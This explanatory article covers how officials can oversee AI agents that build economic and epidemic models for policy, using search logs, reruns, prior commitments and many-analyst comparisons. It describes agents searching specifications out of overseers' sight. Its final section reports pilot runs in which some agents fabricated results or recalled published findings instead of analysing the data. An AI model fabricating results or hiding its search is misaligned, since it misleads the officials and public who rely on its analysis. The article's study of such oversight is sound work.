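# Overseeing AI Agents That Build Economic and Epidemic Models for Policy

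## Where the free choices lie in a policy model

Governments use quantitative models when they weigh a policy. A finance ministry may want to estimate how an earlier minimum-wage rise affected employment, and a health agency may want to project how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill if schools stay open. Until recently, an economist or epidemiologist chose the data, wrote the code, fitted the model and drafted the report. AI agents can now do each of those jobs. An agent is a language model that runs software in a loop. It reads files, writes and runs code, and reads the output, repeating these steps until it has a result to report.

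Data and a question rarely determine a single analysis. The person or agent doing the work has to make dozens of choices on which competent people would differ, and those choices can change the answer. The official who receives the report sees one model and may not be able to tell from the text whether the analyst tried one or several hundred. An overseer therefore has to ask whether the analyst picked the model because of the answer it gave, even if the model contains no mistakes.

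### Regressions and simulations

A regression estimates the effect of a policy that some places adopted and others did not. For the minimum wage, an analyst might write

employment = state effect + year effect + β × minimum wage + controls + error

with employment and the minimum wage in logarithms. The state effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about each state, and the year effect absorbs shocks that hit all states at once. β is the number the ministry wants. It is an elasticity: the percentage change in employment that goes with a 1% change in the minimum wage. The software also returns a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would wander from sample to sample, and a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05.

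A simulation projects what a policy would do, including a policy nobody has tried. It consists of rules that calculate tomorrow's state of the world from today's. A simple epidemic simulation splits a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Each day τSI/N people catch the disease and γI people recover, where τ is the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery. To project the effect of a school closure, the modeller lowers τ by some percentage and runs the model again. The difference between the two runs is the projected effect. Economic simulations work the same way but track households, firms and tax receipts. The modeller also has to calibrate the model, which means setting parameters such as τ and γ from outside evidence or finding values that make the output match chosen data.

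The two kinds of model often meet in one report, because a regression's estimate can serve as a simulation's parameter.

### From the data to the last sentence

A fork is a point in an analysis with two or more defensible options. In the minimum-wage regression, the forks begin before the analyst runs any statistics. The analyst picks a household survey or employers' payroll records, a span of years, and the states to compare. "Employment" can mean people with a job or hours worked. The sample can be teenagers or adults, and *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses this example to show how an agent's choice of population can depend on the size of the effect. Cleaning the data adds more forks, such as how to handle missing wages, people who worked half the year, or a payroll ten times larger than the year before. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018),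 in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, sees little difference between choices in processing and choices in analysis, since both leave the researcher free to reach a different result.

After cleaning the data, the analyst chooses the functional form (such as whether the wage rise has its effect at once or after a year), the control variables and the method for the standard errors. All of this is in the code. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, looked through several archives of political science projects and estimated that a typical project has 500 to 2,500 lines of code, far more than a methods section can describe.

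After the code has run, the analyst still has to choose how to turn the estimate into a verdict. Suppose β is −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.02. One analyst writes that the rise had no detectable effect on jobs. Another writes that a 10% rise may have eliminated up to 1% of jobs. Both statements are consistent with the estimate, but a minister would take them as opposite advice. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), in which agents designed their own tests of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, separates the rule for reaching a verdict from the design choices that produce the estimates.

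In an epidemic simulation, the modeller decides whether to divide people by age and whether recovered people can catch the disease again. The modeller also chooses parameter values, such as how long people stay infectious and how many infections go unnoticed, from research that usually gives ranges. Calibration requires choosing what to match (reported cases, hospital admissions or deaths) and over which weeks, and several sets of parameters may fit the same past data but give different results for the policy. The choice of baseline is also important, because a stay-at-home order achieves less if people would have stayed at home without it. Finally, someone chooses whether to headline the peak or the total, and the median run or a bad one. An economic simulation requires similar choices about how the central bank responds and how long unemployed people take to find work.

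Many simulations report no p-value, so a check designed for significance tests cannot be applied to them directly. This is awkward because most research on selective analysis concerns regressions.

### One question, 120 specifications

A small version of the minimum-wage study shows how fast forks multiply.

| Fork | Defensible options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | people employed; hours worked; full-time-equivalent jobs; new hires | 4 |
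| Sample | teenagers; adults without a degree; restaurant workers | 3 |
| Controls | state and year effects only; add population mix; add industry mix; add both; add both and a separate trend for each state | 5 |
| Standard errors | grouped by state; resampled by state | 2 |

These choices give 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 combinations. Each combination is a specification, a complete set of choices that yields one result. All the defensible specifications for one question and one dataset make up the analysis space. The choice of standard error changes the stated uncertainty but not β, so the 120 specifications contain 60 estimates, each with two p-values. Adding a choice among three starting years raises the number of specifications to 360, and adding two ways of treating missing wages raises it to 720.

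Even that count includes only the choices somebody thought to write down. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of the paths that agents take through an analysis, cites work by Bertran and colleagues, who sorted agents' choices using a fixed list of categories. About a third of the 1,120 items they recovered fell outside the list. In one example, an unlisted decision shifted the conclusion, so an overseer who asks for "all 120" may still miss a choice that matters.

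### Four routes to a biased answer

An analyst who fits all 120 specifications and reports only the one with the largest job loss is doing specification search, which means trying many specifications and reporting a selection of them. P-hacking is specification search aimed at statistical significance, such as trying specifications until a p-value drops below 0.05 and then stopping.

Policy work also gives people reasons to search for null results. A ministry that has already announced a wage rise would like to hear that it won't reduce employment, so it would prefer a specification with an estimate near zero and a large p-value. An auditor who looks only for suspiciously many significant results would approve that specification.

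An analyst can also bias the answer while running a single regression. Say she plots the data first and sees that employment fell among teenagers and hardly moved among other groups. Teenagers hold many minimum-wage jobs, so she reasonably runs the teenage regression and nothing else. If the drop had appeared among restaurant workers, she would have had an equally good reason to study restaurants. Gelman and Loken (2013) named this problem in *The garden of forking paths*. Forking paths are choices made after seeing the data that bias a result even if only one analysis was run. In their notation, y is the data, φ is the full set of choices and T is the test. An analyst who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). One who runs J tests and keeps the best computes T(y; φ_best(y)). The analyst who plotted the data first computes T(y; φ(y)), which is a single test whose choices depend on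 the data. She can truthfully say she tried nothing else, so a list of discarded results would not reveal the bias.

Motivated calibration means choosing a parameter or calibration target for the policy answer it gives, and it enters when the ministry asks for a projection. Suppose a million people work in the affected jobs, the minimum wage is to rise by 10%, and published elasticities run from −0.1 to −0.3. Simple multiplication gives 10,000 lost jobs at one end and 30,000 at the other. An analyst who picks −0.1 because the ministry wants a small number is doing motivated calibration, as is one who fits an epidemic model to certain weeks because they give the desired result. Picking −0.1 because the study behind it covered the most similar labour market would be ordinary calibration, though the two analysts' reports on the minimum wage could be identical.

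### Bias without dishonesty

None of these routes requires bad faith, with the partial exception of the last. In a talk from the early 1980s, quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Taking the Con Out of Econometrics* (2010), the economist Edward Leamer said that researchers at the computer terminal fit "many, perhaps thousands" of models and report the ones they find pleasing. He called this specification search "often well intentioned" but held that it still invalidates the traditional theory of inference. Gelman and Loken came to regret the word "fishing" because researchers who knew they had not fished concluded that they had no problem.

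The same holds for an agent, whether or not agents have intentions. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that when an agent inspects the data, tries alternatives or revises its plan after a first result, its choice already depends on the data it then uses for the test. This can happen even when a researcher innocently asks the agent to find something interesting. An overseer can therefore ask whether the choice would have been different had the results been different, without having to determine motive, which is hard to do for a person and harder for a language model.

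How much these choices matter depends on the data. Gelman and Loken note that multiple possible comparisons do little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is good. Nearly all 120 specifications would then agree, so the choice among them would hardly change the advice. Disputed policies, however, tend to have effects that are small relative to the noise.

### What an agent changes

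Leamer's thousands of models show that the free choices long predate AI, but each additional try now takes less money and time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the risk of specification search depends jointly on the cost of an additional run and the number of defensible choices. Its argument concerns experiments on AI agents, but it extends easily to agents as analysts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fit 100 specifications before choosing one to report, which took about 15 minutes and $1.68 per agent. Brookings' *The train has left the station* describes using AI to produce a twenty-page study of how businesses responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with statistics, charts and a complete replication file, in under an hour. It also warns that if hundreds of researchers run agents on one dataset, somebody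 will find a pattern in the noise and no single researcher's records will show the search, a problem it calls "collective p-hacking."

Easy iteration does much less harm in software, where agents first spread. Fa and Culjak (2026) explain in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that each attempt at a program faces tests it can fail, so more attempts rule out more candidates. An agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset faces no such test, so more attempts mostly add plausible explanations.

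An overseer can check an agent's choices in two ways that are seldom possible with human analysts. The first is a search log, a complete record of every specification the agent fitted, including those it dropped. Because an agent works through commands that a computer can store, the log can be kept with almost no effort. Miao and colleagues recorded the code, result and rationale for each of the 100 specifications. The second is to rerun the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues propose resetting it, giving it a resampled version of the data with the same prompt, and seeing whether it still studies teenagers when their employment falls less. A human economist would remember the original data, so the same test wouldn't work. Rerunning the agent partly addresses the forking-paths problem, which a log alone would miss.

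The record helps only if somebody keeps it and passes it on. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, worries that researchers who hand execution over to an agent may not know what it did or chose not to do. A log of one session also doesn't show whether someone disliked an earlier answer, reworded the prompt and started again. The replay method assumes this doesn't happen, since it requires the prompt to be fixed independently of the data.

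Social scientists are adopting coding agents quickly. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026, in which 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% among the few respondents in public health. By October regular use had reached 40%, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Neither figure describes the whole profession, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to its own product, and gave 400 of them its coding agent, Claude Code, as part of a randomized trial. In that trial, 39% of those given the agent used AI for robustness checks, which refit a model under other choices, compared with 28% of the control group. Specification search involves the same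 refitting and differs from robustness checks only in how somebody decides what to report.

Nearly all of Anthropic's respondents were professors or doctoral students, so the survey is a poor guide to ministries. A survey of 322 members of the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, conducted in April and May 2026, comes a little closer to government. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that 29% had used AI coding tools and 91% wanted clearer standards for disclosing AI use. Disclosure seems to lag behind use. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used language models to search the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for new economics, and found that the share of papers disclosing AI use had risen from zero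 to only about one in twenty. Papers appear well after the work behind them, which explains some of the gap with the surveys. Still, an overseer cannot assume that a person made the choices just because a paper doesn't mention AI.

### Who the overseer may be

The analyst who commissions the work from an agent is closest to it. She writes the prompt, can settle the plan before the agent opens the data, and can keep the log. She may also want a particular answer. Researchers' current habits for checking AI-written code are not encouraging. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) classified 527 researchers' accounts, from a 2025 survey, of a task they had done with AI. More than half had run the code to see whether it worked, but few had written automated tests or asked a colleague to review it. Running the code shows that it runs, but not how many other versions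 ran before it.

A reviewer inside a ministry or health agency comes in later and has the report, perhaps the code, and usually a deadline. She can insist on seeing the log, or the result under another sample, if the agency's rules or her own standing allow it. A journal has more leverage because it can refuse to publish. Fa and Culjak propose that publishers require a runnable analysis package with each submission and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim. But much policy modelling never goes to a journal, or goes there after the policy decision.

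An outside auditor works from whatever the authors have made public, and agents have made this easier too. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran their workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals, with automated sensitivity analysis for each. With the data and code, an auditor can fit the other 119 specifications and see where the published one falls among them. The auditor normally can't tell from a package whether the authors had already done so, because authors include the code for the results they kept.

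## What statistical theory says about hidden search

The harm from a hidden search depends mainly on how many specifications the analyst tried and how strongly their results are correlated. Reports normally include neither number, but short calculations show how great the harm can be.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose the minimum-wage rise had no effect on employment. A single test at the 5% level then comes out non-significant 95% of the time. If an analyst runs m tests with independent results, all m come out non-significant with probability 0.95^m. The probability that she finds at least one significant result to report is therefore

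1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

If there are no real effects, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 64%. The chance rises to 99.4% for 100 tests, the number of specifications that each agent fitted in the study by Miao and colleagues.

Specifications on one dataset are rarely independent, though. The 120 minimum-wage regressions share many of the same workers and years, so a fluke that raises one estimate tends to raise the others. A simple way to model this is to split each standardised result into a shared part and a part of its own:

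T_i = √r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Z_i

Here Z₀ and the Z_i are independent standard normal draws, and r is the correlation between any two results. Z₀ is the same in every specification, so an analyst who picks the largest T is selecting only on the Z_i. The expected largest result is therefore √(1 − r) times its value for independent results. For 100 specifications, it is about 2.5 if the results are independent and about 1.1 if r is 0.8.

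Searching among such similar specifications can still produce a false positive, even though 1.1 is well short of the 1.96 needed for significance, because 1.1 is only an average. When Z₀ happens to be far enough in the desired direction, the search can push the result past 1.96. The last two columns below give the chance of at least one significant result, in either direction, when the true effect is zero.

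| Specifications tried | Expected largest result, independent | Expected largest result, r = 0.8 | False-positive rate, independent | False-positive rate, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 23% | 13% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 99.4% | 36% |

Correlation between specifications greatly reduces the chance of a false positive, but a search over 100 closely related specifications still produces one about seven times as often as the nominal 5% rate.

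A ministry that hopes to find no effect can exploit similar arithmetic. A test with 80% power misses a real effect 20% of the time. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The analyst can then report the miss as "no detectable effect on jobs."

### The share of reported findings that are true

The probability that a statistically significant effect is real depends partly on how plausible the effect was before the test. In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) uses the ratio of a test's power to its false-positive rate. A significant result multiplies the odds that the effect exists by this ratio. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio is 16. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, a significant result raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, so even without hidden search, only 64% of significant findings are true.

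Pollanen then adds a search. The analyst has m legitimate specifications and tries them in turn. If one is significant, she reports it and stops. If it isn't, she publishes the null result with probability q and otherwise moves on to the next. The effective false-positive rate becomes

0.05 × (1 − s^m) / (1 − s), where s = 0.95 × (1 − q)

and the effective power has the same form, with the test's power in place of 0.05 and its miss rate in place of 0.95. If the analyst never settles for a null result, q is 0 and the formula reduces to the 1 − 0.95^m above. Power rises too, but it soon reaches 100% and has nowhere further to go, while the false-positive rate keeps climbing. With the same 10% prior, the share of significant findings that are true falls from 64% to 33% with five specifications, 15% with twenty and 10% with a hundred. At that point a significant result has told the official nothing.

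The collapse is much milder if analysts sometimes accept a null. At q = 0.5, the share stays just above 50% however many specifications are available. Pollanen thinks most real fields are in this intermediate position. They will probably not stay there if agents do the analysis, because an economist who faces another week of coding has a reason to write up the null, whereas an agent can try another specification with almost no effort.

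The formulas behind these numbers treat the tests as independent, which exaggerates the damage from search when the regressions are closely related. They also cover only claims that a result is significant or not, which leaves out most simulations. The results depend heavily on the prior. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, 61% of significant findings are still true after a search over twenty specifications, down from 94% without the search. Search also does not explain every false finding. Pollanen shows that with a 10% prior and the 5% threshold, at most 69% of significant findings can be true at any sample size, even if every analyst runs exactly one test.

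### Why a fixed menu of robustness checks loses its value

Authors usually answer such suspicions with robustness checks. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres (2026) modelled what happens to this defence when tests become easy to run. Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* gives a simpler version in which an editor must decide whether to publish.

Suppose the editor asks for three significant checks of a hypothesis with a 10% prior, and each check has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If the three were a random draw of independent tests, passing all of them would multiply the odds by 16³, or 4,096, and the editor could be 99.8% sure the hypothesis was true. But the author chose which checks to show, and the robustness table looks the same however many she ran. If she ran 20 and showed three that passed, a false hypothesis would produce at least three passes about 8%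 of the time and a true one almost always, so the editor could be only about 60% sure. If she ran 100, a false hypothesis would produce at least three passes 88% of the time, and the editor could be only 11% sure, barely above the prior.

Fishman and Sekeres propose requiring a number of passes proportional to the number of tests an author can run. In the example, an editor who knows that the author can run 100 tests might demand 40 passes, which a true hypothesis would nearly always achieve and a false one almost never would. The blogger dyb reports in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a summary of the working paper, that tightening the significance threshold is a strictly worse remedy in the model, because authors respond by searching harder.

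According to the same summary, Fishman and Sekeres's best-known result is that a paper should have to pass about 7,000 robustness checks. An agent took 14 minutes to reproduce a paper's baseline analysis, while the fastest human reanalysis in a comparison study took 40 hours, so they estimated that a test now takes 1/172 of the time it once did. The median paper in their data reported 50 regressions. They fitted a statistical model to 5,793 specifications from about a hundred economics papers and calculated that, with tests this much faster, a paper would have to pass 6,994 checks to keep false discoveries at 5% of accepted papers.

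Fishman and Sekeres present the figure as an illustration and regard such a requirement as unworkable. The direction of their result seems much more reliable than its size. The cost ratio comes from one timing of one company's agent. The correlation estimate matters at least as much. They found a correlation of only 0.15 between neighbouring specifications, and their model assumes that correlation fades with distance along the list, so each new specification counts for about 85% of an independent test. If all the specifications share one component, like Z₀ above, the thousandth check adds very little and the calculation no longer holds. Their model also counts papers with extremely large t-statistics as true discoveries, although an agent's search might produce some of those as well.

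Sekeres proposes that the editor choose the checks instead. If the editor draws three tests at random from a list that the author could not tailor to the results, three passes are again worth the full factor of 4,096, however many tests the author ran in private. An overseer in a ministry could do the same by requesting a few randomly chosen specifications out of the 120. Correlation between the tests is again a problem, and Sekeres calls the assumption of independence "a failing of the current analysis." With r = 0.8, three random specifications are all significant about once in 70 times when the true effect is zero, compared with once in 8,000 if they are independent. Three passes are still informative, but much less so than the formula suggests.

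Random checks also fail if the author can choose the question. Even if the editor examines every reasonable specification and a false hypothesis survives only 1% of the time, an author who quietly screens 100 false hypotheses has a 63% chance of finding one that survives. Sekeres acknowledges that the model takes the hypothesis and the list of tests as given, and that nobody has yet solved the game in which authors choose both with the editor's rule in mind.

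### Stricter thresholds and wider intervals

McCloskey and Michaillat (2022), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, keep the single reported test and ask how large it has to be if everyone p-hacks. Simply correcting for the number of tests that researchers run today would not work, since a higher bar gives them a reason to run more. In their model a researcher keeps testing until she gets a significant result or runs out of time. They look for the threshold at which false positives occur 5% of the time after researchers have adjusted to it. If γ is the probability of completing another test before the deadline, the threshold is the ordinary one for a significance level of

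0.05 × (1 − γ) / (1 − 0.05γ)

They estimate γ from the share of social-science and medical studies that researchers abandoned before getting results. The estimates lie between about 0.73 and 0.91, which leads to a rule of using one fifth of the usual significance level. For a two-sided test, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.57. The correction still holds when specifications are positively correlated, but it is then more cautious than necessary.

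Those estimates describe human researchers. If an agent's budget allows 95 attempts on average when there is no effect, γ is 0.99 and the critical value is about 3.5. At 950 attempts, the critical value is about 4.0. McCloskey and Michaillat show that it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to know roughly how much searching the analyst could do. Raising the threshold also doesn't help against an analyst who wants a null result, because it makes a null result easier to get.

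A range of estimates avoids this last problem. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, define a "hacking interval" as the smallest and largest value of a result that an analyst could obtain within a set of reasonable choices. They use "hacking" to describe honest work among many alternatives, and ask whether another honest researcher could have reached a different conclusion. In one version, the analyst lists the choices, so the interval for the minimum wage would run from the lowest to the highest estimate among the 120 specifications. In the other, which they call tethered, the interval is the range of results across all models that fit the observed data well enough, so no list is needed.

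The tethered version looks especially useful for simulations because it requires no p-value. An epidemiologist could find every set of parameters that fits past hospital admissions almost as well as the best one, then report the smallest and largest effect of closing schools. If the range is narrow, choosing among those sets to get a preferred answer cannot have changed the result much, and nobody needs to investigate the modeller. A wide range is harder to use, because a single odd model that fits well enough can stretch it, and because it shows only what a search could have achieved. Coker and colleagues also suggest that if the hacking interval is wide but the published results in a literature sit close together, researchers may share a bias.

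### Does p-hacking make publication bias worse?

*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) shows that p-hacking can increase or reduce the bias that journals create by preferring significant results, depending on the kind of p-hacking. Fast p-hacking changes the p-value a lot from one attempt to the next, as when a researcher discards a failed experiment and runs it again. In the paper's model, it always increases the bias in published estimates. Slow p-hacking changes the p-value in small steps, through choices such as where to cut off outliers. It increases the bias when journals favour significant results only weakly, but reduces it when they favour them strongly.

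The second finding makes sense if journals publish almost nothing but significant results. The published estimates then come disproportionately from studies that overshot the true effect by luck. Slow p-hacking pushes some near misses just over the significance threshold. Their estimates are inflated too, but usually by less, so the average published estimate moves back toward the truth. When Cai and colleagues fitted their model to existing collections of studies, they found that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54% of the publication bias in research on behavioural nudges, and increased the bias by 27% in research on development aid and growth. They call this evidence suggestive, and it depends on the assumption that true effects are normally distributed.

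Cai and colleagues' result offers little reassurance to a health agency with a single report, because it concerns the average estimate across a literature. They say that it leaves out other harms, such as additional false positives. It is also unclear which kind of p-hacking agents do. Adjusting an outlier rule is slow p-hacking, which changes the p-value gradually, but an agent that switches from studying teenagers to studying restaurant workers may get a very different p-value.

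### Why an overseer needs more than the report

All of these methods require information that a report normally leaves out, such as the number of tests, the analyst's willingness to accept a null, or the list of alternatives. Closer reading cannot replace that information. Suppose one analyst chooses the teenage regression before opening the data, while another fits all 120 specifications and keeps the teenage regression because it shows the largest job loss. The two could submit identical reports, and no reader, human or AI, could tell from the text which analyst had searched.

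The argument shows only that some searches leave no trace in the report. In other cases, the analyst may mention the other specifications she tried, or the p-value may be 0.049 in a sample with an odd age cutoff. Slow p-hacking tends to stop just past the significance threshold, which creates a pile-up of results there. Researchers look for it with caliper tests, which compare the number of results just above and just below the threshold. But a caliper test needs many results, and a single p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence of a search because honest analyses produce such values too. An analyst with a fast agent also needn't stop just past the threshold. If there is no effect, the smallest of 100 independent p-values averages about 0.01.

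A knowledgeable reader may also notice when a paper leaves out discussion of an important choice. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers and found that in 42% of cases the original paper did not discuss the choices the agents considered most threatening to its claim. Such an omission is a good reason to ask questions, though it could equally reflect a word limit or a choice that never occurred to anyone.

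Sometimes a reported number is inconsistent with the data. Coker and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Some people's scores fell outside the hacking interval, so no model that Coker and colleagues defined as reasonable would have produced them. Such a result needs explaining, but the cause may be an error in the inputs.

So an overseer can find reasons to suspect selection by reading a report, but to rule it out she needs at least one of four things from outside the report.

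Under a prior commitment, the analyst fixes the specification before seeing the data. In Pollanen's model, this returns m to 1 and restores the 5% false-positive rate, provided the analyst complies. A search log lets the overseer count the tests the analyst ran, a number missing from the robustness table. A reference distribution of results from other defensible analyses shows whether the reported result is typical or extreme, and so how much a search could have mattered, but it doesn't show whether anyone searched.

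The fourth is new data. When there is no effect, the best of 100 independent results has an expected value of 2.5, but the same specification has an expected value of zero on fresh data, because the analyst did not use those data to select it. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, builds this into an agent's workflow for combining economic forecasts, with an evaluation on held-out data after the search ends. If the analyst sees a disappointing score and searches again, the holdout becomes part of the search and no longer provides an unbiased test.

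Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to treating robustness, preregistration and similar checks as necessary and sufficient signs of good science. The objection also applies to hidden search, since an analyst can search and reach the right answer, or commit to a single regression that is wrong. If states that raised their minimum wage were already growing faster for reasons the regression omits, an estimate that follows its preregistered plan will still be biased, and new data from the same states will probably reproduce the bias. Pollanen shows that when such a bias persists, a larger sample makes a false causal finding more likely to be significant.

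## Many analysts on one dataset: human teams and AI agents

Researchers can measure how much defensible analyses differ by giving many teams the same data and hypothesis. Each team works separately and submits an estimate with its code or a description of its method. Because the teams all start from the same data, differences between their estimates must come from the analysts' choices or mistakes rather than from chance in sampling.

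A many-analyst study gives an overseer a rough reference distribution of answers to one question. The organisers publish all the results together, so the teams usually have little to gain from any particular answer. The spread is therefore a reasonable guide to how much analysts differ when nobody is pushing them towards a particular result.

### How far human teams disagree

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams submitted 29 different specifications. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, so a sports ministry that commissioned a single analysis could have received either answer without any misconduct by the analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) took this split as the starting point for a similar experiment with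 AI agents.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, chose a question closer to policy: whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test this using survey data from many countries. Although 83% of the researchers had taught data analysis, their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. According to Live Science's *Underneath most scientific findings may lie a hidden 'universe of uncertainty'*, 28.5% concluded that the hypothesis was correct. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* later gave agents the same question.

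More than 95% of the variation in the teams' numerical results remained unexplained after Breznau and colleagues had coded every decision they could identify. They had expected to explain this spread, because they had observed each team's workflow and measured its expertise and prior beliefs. One reason for the unexplained variation may be that choices work in combination. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) cites a later simulation of the teams' possible choices, in which combinations of choices explained much of the variation but no single choice did. An overseer who reviews a report's choices one at a time could approve each of them and still miss what produced the result.

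Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the study makes social science look less reliable than it is. The teams could choose between two measures of immigration and among six measures of support for policies ranging from pensions to housing, so in effect they tested several hypotheses. Most estimates lay in a narrow range around zero, in line with an earlier study that had mostly failed to support the hypothesis. Much of the variation was also between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

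Engzell's objection is a good reason not to treat the whole spread of results as disagreement about one fact. It is less reassuring for government work, because officials also ask vague questions. If an official asks whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state without saying whether she means pensions or housing, the analyst may pick one without her ever knowing.

In the largest of these studies, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 finance teams the same 720 million trades in a European stock-index future and six hypotheses to test, such as whether the market had become more or less efficient over time. They call the variation from analyst to analyst "nonstandard error", to distinguish it from standard error, which measures variation from sample to sample. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the interquartile range of the teams' estimates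 (the width of the middle half) was about as large as the standard error of an individual estimate. The confidence interval in an ordinary report covers only sampling variation, so it leaves out a source of uncertainty of similar size.

These three projects each used a single dataset, which makes it hard to say how typical their spreads are. The Multi100 project had 507 analysts reanalyse 100 published studies in economics, political science and psychology. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) used 82 of those studies as a benchmark for language models. The human reanalysts reached the original study's conclusion in 83% of the studies, but their average estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 28%. A different analyst will therefore usually reach the same conclusion but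 often estimate a different effect size, which matters a great deal when a ministry feeds the estimate into a simulation.

### Whether the analysts' politics explain the spread

None of this shows that analysts lean towards answers they like. Borjas and Breznau looked for this in the immigration study, whose organisers had asked participants beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Their data cover 1,253 models estimated by 158 researchers in 71 teams. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration.

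Of the pro-immigration teams' estimates, 2.8% were negative and significant, compared with 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams'. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, size and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a gap between the two groups equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Breznau's original analysis had found no link between teams' views on immigration and their results. Borjas and Breznau argue that it could not have found one, because its regression held the teams' design choices constant. If politics affects teams' results through their choice of design, holding the design constant removes the effect.

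They then identified five choices that seemed to carry the effect:

- whether to combine the survey's questions into one index
- whether to measure immigration as a stock of foreign-born residents or as a yearly flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for variation between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to add the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination and compared the combinations the two groups picked. The difference was 0.058, or 68% of the full gap of 0.085. With another measure of the teams' politics, the share was 54%. Reviewers who did not know whose designs they were reading also scored both politically committed groups lower than the moderate teams.

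The finding is now in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argue that they rest on a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau coded some variables effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the pattern. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, this happened because each of these teams was the only one in its disciplinary category. The regression adjusts for the average of every category, so a team alone in its category adds nothing to the estimated effect of politics. When the four teams are included, the effect is no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that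 nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions.

Both sides ran many robustness checks. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 specifications and found an effect significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero in 81. Each side chose which specifications to include, so their dispute about analysts' choices also depends on the specifications they chose.

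The evidence seems too weak to justify treating an analyst's known politics as a guide to the bias in a report. The unadjusted averages hardly differ (0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams), and the large gap appears only after adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau describe the work as exploratory and warn about the small number of anti-immigration teams. They also could not see how the teams arrived at their designs, because nobody recorded the specifications that teams tried and dropped.

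### Thousands of AI analysts

Researchers can record every step an agent takes and can assign it an attitude at random, which nobody can do with a person's politics. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with agents built on four language models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, which removed some of the ambiguity that Engzell had criticised. It then had up to an hour to clean the data, choose a model, write a report and decide whether the data supported the hypothesis.

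One of the three datasets was Silberzahn's football data. Another came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows experienced programmers. The third came from American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that match their declared ideology more closely.

In pilot runs, some agents made up results and reported them confidently. Others recalled the published football findings from training instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, and score the analysis on criteria such as whether it estimated the right quantity. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

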